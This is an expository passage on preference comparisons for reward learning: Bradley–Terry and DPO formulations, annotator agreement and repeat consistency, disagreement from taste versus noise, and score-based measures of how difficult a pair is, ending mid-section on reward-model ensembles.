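# Estimating and Ordering the Difficulty of Preference Comparisons for Reward Learning

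## What is a preference comparison, and what can make one difficult?

A preference comparison is a judgment about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect many of these judgments, from people or from other AI models, and use them to train a model toward responses that people find helpful, accurate and safe. The person or model making the judgment is called the annotator. A prompt, its two responses and the judgment form a preference pair, in which the preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

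Comparing two answers is easier for an annotator than alternatives such as scoring each one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the better of two answers with confidence. The rater's confidence depends on the pair. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give examples of large and small rating gaps from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated the responses. For a question about how many days a cat's egg takes to hatch, the chosen response, rated 9, explains that cats are mammals and bear live young, while the rejected response, rated 1, gives an incubation time of two to three weeks. Another prompt is a request for a creative replacement for one word in a sentence about a brainstorming session.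 Both responses substitute "INFUSE" and differ only in whether ideas go "into" the session or "to" it. Both were rated 8, but the dataset still lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

The second pair is a near-tie, meaning its responses are almost equally good. Near-ties are common. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the two ratings differ by less than one point.

### From comparisons to a reward model

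In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair is better, and use those judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

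Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden true reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards:

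$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows how quickly labels become less reliable as the gap closes. Its last column gives how many independent labels a majority vote needs to pick the better response 95% of the time.

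| True reward gap | Chance that a label favours the better response | Labels per 100 that favour the worse one | Labels for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | neither is better | none suffices |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 45 | about 270 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 | 1 |

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the observed verdicts become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

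$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over all pairs in the dataset. If the model already scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the loss on that pair is about 0.05 and training barely moves the scores. At a gap of 0 the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the *rejected* response 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05 and the push on the scores is close to its maximum. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore pulls hard in the wrong direction, while a mistaken label on a near-tie pulls with moderate force. Mistakes on near-ties are simply much more common.

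Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the results of these formulas. A single response's score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a pair's difficulty has to come from the gap between its two scores.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the model's less visible assumptions about annotators. Every response has one fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair. (Using a Gaussian distribution instead gives the closely related Thurstone model.) Because the distribution is the same for every pair, only a small reward gap can make a pair difficult. The model adds no extra noise for pairs that demand specialist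 knowledge, and it doesn't distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

Preference data for reward modelling are also sparse. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. The reward model has to generalise from the text of other responses to score a new one, and one label is not enough to tell how difficult a pair is.

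### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the last stage of RLHF, where the language model maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. That problem has an exact solution, and solving it backwards expresses the reward through the probabilities of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the implicit reward gap:

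$$\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}, \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model. DPO replaces the difference of scores in the Bradley–Terry loss with this gap. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit gap is only 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.53. The gap measures change relative to the reference model, so it can be positive while the trained model is still more likely to produce the rejected response.

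### Four things that go by the name of difficulty

Researchers call a pair difficult for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

**The responses are nearly equal.** The "INFUSE" pair is difficult only for this reason. It takes seconds to read and requires no expertise, but there is almost no difference in quality to find, so more effort by the annotator would not help much. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), pairs of annotators compared mathematical solutions on several dimensions, and both annotators independently recorded ties where two solutions were similar. Ties in that study mostly reflect closeness rather than indecision.

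A tie in the ratings is weaker evidence of difficulty, because it depends on who did the rating. Pang and colleagues list two replies to "Hello! How have you been?" among the pairs with the smallest rating gap. One reply disclaims having any feelings, and the other says it is doing well. Both were rated 7, but a reader who dislikes disclaimers would have no trouble choosing between them.

**The judgment needs knowledge or long reading.** An annotator can miss even a large difference in quality. To create such pairs, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one of them. An annotator who overlooks a single false statement among many true ones tends to fall back on writing style, and human annotators missed a fair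 share of these errors. GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 63% of the time when simply told to select the better text, 78% with a more elaborate prompt but without the tool, and 81% with a tool that checked individual claims by web search. The responses stayed the same throughout, so the comparisons became less difficult only for that annotator.

For one pair of mathematical solutions, 526 and 653 words long, both annotators gave the same decisive verdict on all five dimensions. Someone who could not follow the mathematics would have to choose between them almost at random.

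**Annotators want different things.** Asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53. Both responses take less than two minutes to read, and many people will firmly prefer one, but they will disagree about which. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) takes this example from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators picked opposite winners and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. In samples of diverging pairs examined by hand, disagreement about length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%.

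The Bradley–Terry formula gives such a split the same probability as a near-tie. Suppose half of all annotators have a reward gap of 3 in favour of the long answer and the other half a gap of 3 in favour of the short one. Each person picks their preferred answer about 95% of the time, but the population divides 50 to 50, as it would over two identical responses. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, because those with strong preferences would mostly repeat their choices. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't allow this check. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which annotators diverged and pairs on which they agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's individual label.

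The distinction determines which labels count as noise, namely those that would change if the comparison were repeated or that contradict what the annotator would say on reflection. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats disagreement from inattention, unclear guidelines or clerical error as noise to remove, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal to keep. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors and warns that they interact, so an ambiguous text may divide one group of readers but not another. In practice, the cause of a given label is hard to recover. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the two responses, partly to help separate differing opinions from low confidence and uneven care.

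An annotator may also have no preference to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term *non-attitude* from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because the task demands one, such as a rating of a routine greeting. They accept that judgments about clear quality differences probably reflect stable preferences, but they doubt this for value-laden and unfamiliar questions.

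**The learning model cannot yet represent the distinction.** A pair can be difficult for the model in training regardless of how difficult the annotator found it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tracked when a DPO-trained model begins to consistently distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, and found that different training runs learn pairs in much the same order. They then sorted about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard by this kind of measure and trained models of three sizes on them. A model with 3 billion parameters performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion after the easiest 81%. This fits their explanation that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity, though a larger model might also just tolerate bad labels better.

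To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test is not decisive, because reversal helps only where more than half the labels are wrong. On near-ties with a true gap of 0.2, about 45% of the labels are wrong before the reversal and 55% after it. Performance would therefore have failed to recover whether the hard pairs were near-ties or correctly labelled pairs that the model could not learn.

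A pair can be difficult for the model but easy for the annotator. For example, a mathematician may see at once which of two proofs is sound, while a small model has no internal feature that tracks soundness. A pair can also be easier for the model than for annotators. If the labels in a dataset mostly favour longer answers, a model can pick up the length difference in the necklace pair early in training, while annotators remain split over which answer is better. Calling a pair difficult therefore requires specifying for whom and by which measure.

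### Curricula and the problem of near-ties

If pairs differ in difficulty, a developer can choose the order in which a model meets them. A curriculum is a planned order of training data, usually from easy to hard. The idea goes back at least to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a small neural network learned a simple grammar only when it "started small"; other researchers seriously questioned that finding six years later. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea its name in machine learning and a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the full distribution of training examples. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on

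$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where the weight $W_\lambda(z)$ of an example may rise from stage to stage but never fall, the variety of the examples (their entropy) keeps increasing, and every weight equals 1 at the end. In one of their experiments a network learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It made fewer errors on the general shapes than a network that had trained on them from the start.

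Under this definition, easy examples never leave the training set. Much work on preference data instead sorts the pairs once and goes through them a single time, so training ends on only the hardest pairs. If those are mostly near-ties, the model trains last on the least dependable data. A third procedure drops the hard pairs altogether, which is not a curriculum in the 2009 sense.

Whether any of this helps depends on how useful near-ties are as training data. Zhao observes that if every rejected response is plainly bad, a model may learn coarse habits of format and refusal but not subtle truthfulness, and that if the responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical information that one label carries about the reward gap is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function evaluated at that gap. This is 0.25 for an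 exact tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so a label on the tied pair carries more than five times as much information. But the calculation assumes that errors are random and that their rate depends only on the gap. If annotators comparing two similar answers lean toward the longer or more assertive one, their labels on close pairs will be biased, and collecting more labels from the same people will not average out the bias.

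Bengio and colleagues found a small example of this conflict. They trained a simple classifier on 50 points from two overlapping clusters, then trained it on only the easy points, those on the correct side of the ideal boundary. The error rate was 17.1% with all the points and 16.3% with only the easy ones. They noted that difficult examples could in principle have been more informative, but here probably hindered learning. Selecting the easy points required knowing the ideal boundary in advance. For preference pairs, nobody knows that boundary, and the labels that might help locate it are least reliable when the two responses are close.

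## How reliable are people when two responses are nearly equal?

Researchers check the reliability of preference labels by measuring how often two annotators choose the same response, and how often one annotator makes the same choice when shown the pair again later. Two people can disagree because one made a mistake or because they want different things. Someone who reverses their own choice after three days probably hasn't changed their tastes, so repeated judgments come closer to measuring only noise.

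In the gift-necklace example, people split evenly into two groups with strong, opposite preferences. Each person would repeat their choice about 91% of the time, but two people picked at random would agree only 50% of the time. If no one preferred either response, both figures would be 50%.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose two annotators each pick the better response with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

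$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Two people flipping coins agree half the time, so 50% is the agreement rate expected by chance. If all pairs are equally difficult, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each annotator's accuracy, $p$, is about 0.84. Accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because the two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them makes an error.

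But pairs differ in difficulty. Agreement would also be 72.6% if everyone judged 45% of the pairs correctly and guessed on the other 55%, which would make the average $p$ about 0.73. If errors are independent and nobody does worse than chance on any pair, the true average is between 0.73 and 0.84. It could be lower if annotators share a bias, because two people who both lean toward the longer answer will agree on their mistakes.

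### Early agreement rates

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers hired people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts and also judged some of the pairs themselves. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where one came from a less trained model and the other was written by a person. They sorted the pairs by the source of the summaries, not by the votes, so the gap in agreement doesn't follow from how the pairs were sorted. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

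In that work, taking the majority choice of three hired labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally difficult and errors were independent, the formula would predict a rise to about 78%. If every disagreement came from pairs on which everyone was guessing, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. So many of the difficult pairs in this dataset probably had a better summary that people could identify, but not every time.

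Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, returned to the same data and argued that agreement depends heavily on the "quality differential" between two summaries. In their low-agreement example, 22 annotators split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip. Both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. In another pair, all 22 preferred the same summary. These examples fit the argument, but the vote counts alone don't prove it, because two groups of annotators with strong, opposite tastes could also split 11 to 11.

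The agreement rates that later work cites most come from two 2022 papers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researchers compared their own choices with those of crowd workers and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. They had excluded comparisons where the worker gave the weakest available preference, so those can't explain the low figure. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled its training data. A second group, which took no screening test and labelled no training data, had a higher agreement rate of 77.3%.

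| People compared | Agreement | Implied $p$ if all pairs are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, hardest summary pairs (2020) | about 65% | 0.77 |
| Researchers, easiest summary pairs (2020) | about 80% | 0.89 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers (2022) | about 63% | 0.75 |
| OpenAI training labellers (2022) | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI held-out labellers (2022) | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.87 |

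The rows come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the groups by skill. The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when a single judgment covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. When they judged the two separately, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Part of the disagreement in the combined judgment was presumably about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

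### Asking the same person twice

Far fewer projects have asked annotators to repeat a comparison. The most relevant result comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants read two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to the participant's personal memories and the other without it. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same".

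Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted how often a participant preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed. The last column below adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
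|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, as one would expect, but the sample is too small to settle whether the difference is real. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 37. If strength made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in six. These calculations are optimistic because they treat the 75 judgments as independent, when they come from only ten people. Researchers would need about 150 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

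Two design details affect what the percentages mean. A participant who chose "about the same" on the second occasion counted as not repeating the choice. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties, so someone answering at random with that share of ties would repeat the original choice only 41% of the time. The interval for slight preferences extends just below that figure, so the data don't quite rule out guessing. The pairs were also not typical near-ties, because a language model had selected the 15 with the most substantial differences related to memory from 100 candidates per participant. Repeat agreement could well be lower on pairs like the two "INFUSE" sentences. Even with this selection, the researchers used only the "much better" judgments, 291 pairs, to train and test their reward model.

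People can be more consistent when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point. Different annotators still disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison with preferences is limited, because similarity is a different judgment and a one-point change on a five-point preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

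In the *RobotEQ 3.0* benchmark (2026), participants chose among robot actions in the same 20 scenarios twice. The benchmark gives more weight to people whose choices were stable, so a person with unusual but consistent preferences keeps their influence. They would lose it under a rule that rewarded agreement with the majority.

### Does a stated strong preference predict what others will choose?

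If annotators say how strongly they prefer a response, their answers might identify near-ties without repeated judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) tested this idea on HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Annotators had marked one response as "slightly better" (1), "better" (2) or "much better" (3), with a plus or minus sign showing which response they preferred.

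For each pair with at least three judgments, Khorasani and colleagues held out each annotator's judgment in turn. If the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged the strengths of preference those annotators had stated and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that response too. This produced 7,165 held-out judgments in the part of the data reserved for checking the result.

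| Average strength among the other annotators | Held-out judgments | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest groups was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates don't measure how confident an annotator was and apply only where the remaining annotators already agree.

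NVIDIA's filtering also limits which disagreements the dataset can show. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, so the smallest possible disagreement about which response is better is +1 against −1, which already spans two points. The only split vote that can remain is therefore two annotators rating one response "slightly better" and one rating the other "slightly better".

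That explains both of the 100% results. Whenever the other two annotators average more than 1.5, the filter has already removed every pair on which the third could disagree. The 96.35% figure is also inflated. A unanimous pair contributes three held-out judgments to the audit, but a split pair contributes only one, because the other two annotators agree only when the dissenter is left out. The published counts imply that 118 of 2,467 pairs (4.8%) had a split vote, although dissenting votes make up only 1.6% of the held-out judgments. The audit is good evidence that split votes in the released data occur among weak preferences, but the filter guarantees this. The audit can't show how often people disagree about near-ties before filtering.

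*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after such filtering for an earlier dataset from the same company. It uses a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after the same filtering, and 0.878 after pairs with an average preference near zero were also removed. High agreement in a published preference dataset may therefore be due more to filtering than to how reliably people judge.

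The raw preferences in that dataset contain useful information about close pairs. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no tie option, to stop them "sitting on the fence" and make them look for small differences. The same annotators also rated each response separately. Among pairs whose responses received the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response, so equal ratings don't imply that annotators were guessing.

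Slight preferences may also be more easily swayed by irrelevant factors. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, while stronger preferences were nearly balanced, at about 23% and 22%. A tendency to favour the answer read last would explain this, although the second response may also have been better more often.

### Disagreement that is not noise

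Noise, differences of taste and the lack of any prior preference lead to different patterns when researchers collect more judgments.

| | Same person, asked again | Different people | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | Choices vary around a real preference | Choices vary in much the same way | The majority settles on the better response |
| **Difference of taste** | Mostly the same choice | Stable camps | The size of each camp becomes clearer |
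| **No prior preference** | Close to chance, or dependent on order and wording | No stable camps | The vote approaches 50–50 or reflects how the pair was presented |

The best evidence for differences of taste comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second. Random error on near-ties would rarely produce strong preferences in both directions.

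To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten. Three of the researchers then independently coded another 50 pairs from each. Length was the most common cause, but unclear prompts contributed to 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting to 20% and 32%, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's good qualities in a sentence, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, both responses declined the request, but in different ways.

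Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They excluded pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference, where random error should be most common. They also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, without asking the annotators, so a difference between two responses, such as length, may not be the reason people disagreed. The coders agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Neither dataset has repeated judgments by the same person, which would show directly whether the opposing preferences were stable.

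*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting cases where only one of them declared a tie. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups agreed internally, the crowd workers and experts still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Noise alone could explain this apparent difference between experts and crowd workers. If all four annotators independently picked the better response 82% of the time and never declared ties, two unanimous groups would also contradict each other on about 9% of such pairs. Telling the two explanations apart would again require repeated judgments.

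Jha also reports that the majority labels of experts and crowd workers differed slightly less often when the two models that wrote the responses were closer in quality. The labels differed on 48.1% of pairs when the models were closely matched, 50.3% in the middle group, and 51.4% when the models were furthest apart. This seems to conflict with the idea that closeness causes disagreement, but the gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two responses. A strong and a weak model may answer a simple question equally well, while two strong models can give very different answers to a hard one. The result is a good reason not to use the models' overall ranking to identify near-ties, but it doesn't show how agreement varies with the quality gap between the responses themselves.

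### Do annotators know what they preferred?

The choice may not reflect a settled preference at all. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces what a person chose and checks whether they notice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from Anthropic's public dataset. For half of the comparisons, they then had to explain their choice. On four of those explanation pages, the response shown as their choice was the one they had rejected.

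Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu concludes that people partly form their preferences while answering, so labels depend on how the task elicits them.

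The best reply is that the experiment tests memory and willingness to object more than preference. Participants chose before the swap, with both responses in view. In ordinary annotation, that choice would go into the dataset and nobody would replace it afterwards. Wu argues that whether people silently notice a swap makes no difference, because annotation platforms record only labels, but a platform would have recorded the label before this swap happened.

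The written explanations also weaken Wu's interpretation. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, although the page showed the other one. In 42 cases the reasons fitted the substitute, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either response. Nine participants never objected to the swap but described it in the final questionnaire. Many people evidently remembered something about their choice and either didn't notice the mismatch or didn't mention it.

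Wu never asked participants to judge the same pair twice, and lists the stability of repeated choices as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is better evidence about the labels than the swaps are. The swaps do cast doubt on using written explanations, which HelpSteer3, for example, required with every judgment, as a quality check. Explanations for unnoticed swaps were no different in length or timing from genuine ones, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a considered choice.

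### When there may be no preference to measure

Besides non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference, Ghafouri and colleagues (April 2026) describe preferences that annotators make up on the spot. They looked for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with ratings from 1 to 100. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the first annotator's scores to having no preference. They think the second annotator was choosing between two reasonable views of the answer, as balanced or as evasive.

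They classified 44 such cases and put 25 in the first category and 14 in the second. These counts don't show how common either problem is, because the sample included only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depended on the content of the exchange, so a greeting was likely to count as a case of no preference more or less by definition. Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean unstable comparisons, since someone who uses the rating scale differently from one day to the next may still prefer the same response every time.

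The most serious objection, which Ghafouri and colleagues discuss, is that existing statistical models can already handle this. Someone who chooses one response 75% of the time has a weak preference, and someone who chooses it 50% of the time has none, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward gap of zero. On this view, a separate category is unnecessary given enough labels and perhaps a model that allows some annotators to be noisier than others.

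Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors are not random. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts, annotators with above-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random scatter around a shared opinion, removing those people should not shift the ratings in one direction. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, though, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent.

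If people without a preference fall back on a habit, such as choosing the second response or the longer one, their choices would look consistent, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them would attribute the habit to a real difference in reward. Researchers could test for a position habit by showing the same nearly equal pair twice with the order of the responses swapped. An annotator with a weak but real preference would tend to choose the same response both times, while one without a preference would choose at random or keep choosing the same position.

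## How can scores and models estimate a pair's difficulty?

Repeated human judgments cost too much for datasets with tens of thousands of pairs, so developers usually estimate difficulty from scores. They may use ratings that came with the dataset, scores from a reward model, or the behaviour of the model they are training. Each gives a version of the reward gap, which is positive when the scores agree with the label.

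The same score gaps can produce different difficulty rankings. In the table below, the chosen response scores higher in pair A, the two responses tie in pair B, and the rejected response scores higher in pair C.

| Pair | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | −3 | 3 | 3.05 |

The absolute gap ranks the tie as the hardest pair and A and C as equally easy. C is the hardest by loss, although it may be mislabeled. Sorting by signed gap from lowest to highest gives the same order as the loss. A developer who drops the "hardest" pairs would therefore remove near-ties if they used the absolute gap, and apparent mislabels if they used the loss or the signed gap.

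Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for training on pairs with small gaps. Their argument is about near-ties, since the model is most uncertain when the gap is zero, and among pairs with no negative gap, a zero gap also gives the strongest training signal. But their procedure selects pairs from the lowest signed gap upward, so it takes every pair with a negative gap before any tie. They acknowledge that a negative gap suggests a reversed preference. If a quarter of a dataset had negative gaps, selecting 10% this way would pick only apparent mislabels and no near-ties.

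### Stored ratings and outside reward models

The easiest measure to compute is the difference between the two ratings stored in the dataset, such as the 9 and the 1 for the cat's egg answers. It shows how close the two responses seemed to the rater, but the scale may be too coarse to register a real difference. For example, annotators consistently preferred one response in some HelpSteer2 pairs with equal ratings.

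Gao and colleagues compared rating gaps with how hard pairs are for a model to learn. They sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the label on a pair it did not train on. For each group, they plotted the rating gaps from GPT-4 and from a reward model called ArmoRM. Difficult pairs tended to have more strongly negative gaps, but the groups overlapped so much that neither gap could reliably identify a difficult pair. Response length did no better. Because this comparison treats validation loss as the correct measure of difficulty, it can't show that the ratings are wrong about which responses are close, only that rating gaps and validation loss are not interchangeable.

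An outside reward model, one already trained on other data, gives finer scores and works on pairs that have no ratings. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model's scores with human confidence, using OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons, in which annotators had stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored both summaries in each pair, and the absolute gap between the scores rose clearly with human confidence. A language model of the same size also labelled the pairs less accurately as human confidence fell, so people and strong models seem to find many of the same pairs difficult.

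This is good evidence that the absolute gap tracks difficulty across a dataset, but weaker evidence that it does so for any single pair. Stated confidence is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. An annotator may feel unsure because two summaries are almost equally good or because the original post was confusing, and a confident annotator may still be wrong.

Reward models can be badly wrong on pairs that they score as easy. In an example from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find the name of Zulu soldiers in a passage, or to reply "No answer" if it isn't there. The passage doesn't contain the name, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above "No answer". Reward models also disagree about which pairs are easy. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More* that some of the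 pairs with the widest score gap under one strong reward model were ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results.

Scoring costs grow with the number of pairs, the size of the model and, in Lin and colleagues' estimate, the square of the text length. They also tested a cheaper scorer, namely the reward model they were training. It scores all $N$ pairs, trains on the quarter with the largest gaps, rescores the remaining three quarters, and continues in this way for four stages. The total is

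$$N + \tfrac{3}{4}N + \tfrac{1}{2}N = \tfrac{9}{4}N$$

scored pairs, since the last quarter needs no sorting. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need only about a quarter of the computation of a single pass with the 70-billion-parameter one.

### The mean and spread over several reward models

One way to guard against the errors of a single reward model is to train several. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, each time with the data in a different random order. If $d_m$ is the signed gap that model $m$ gives a pair, the mean and standard deviation over $M = 10$ models are

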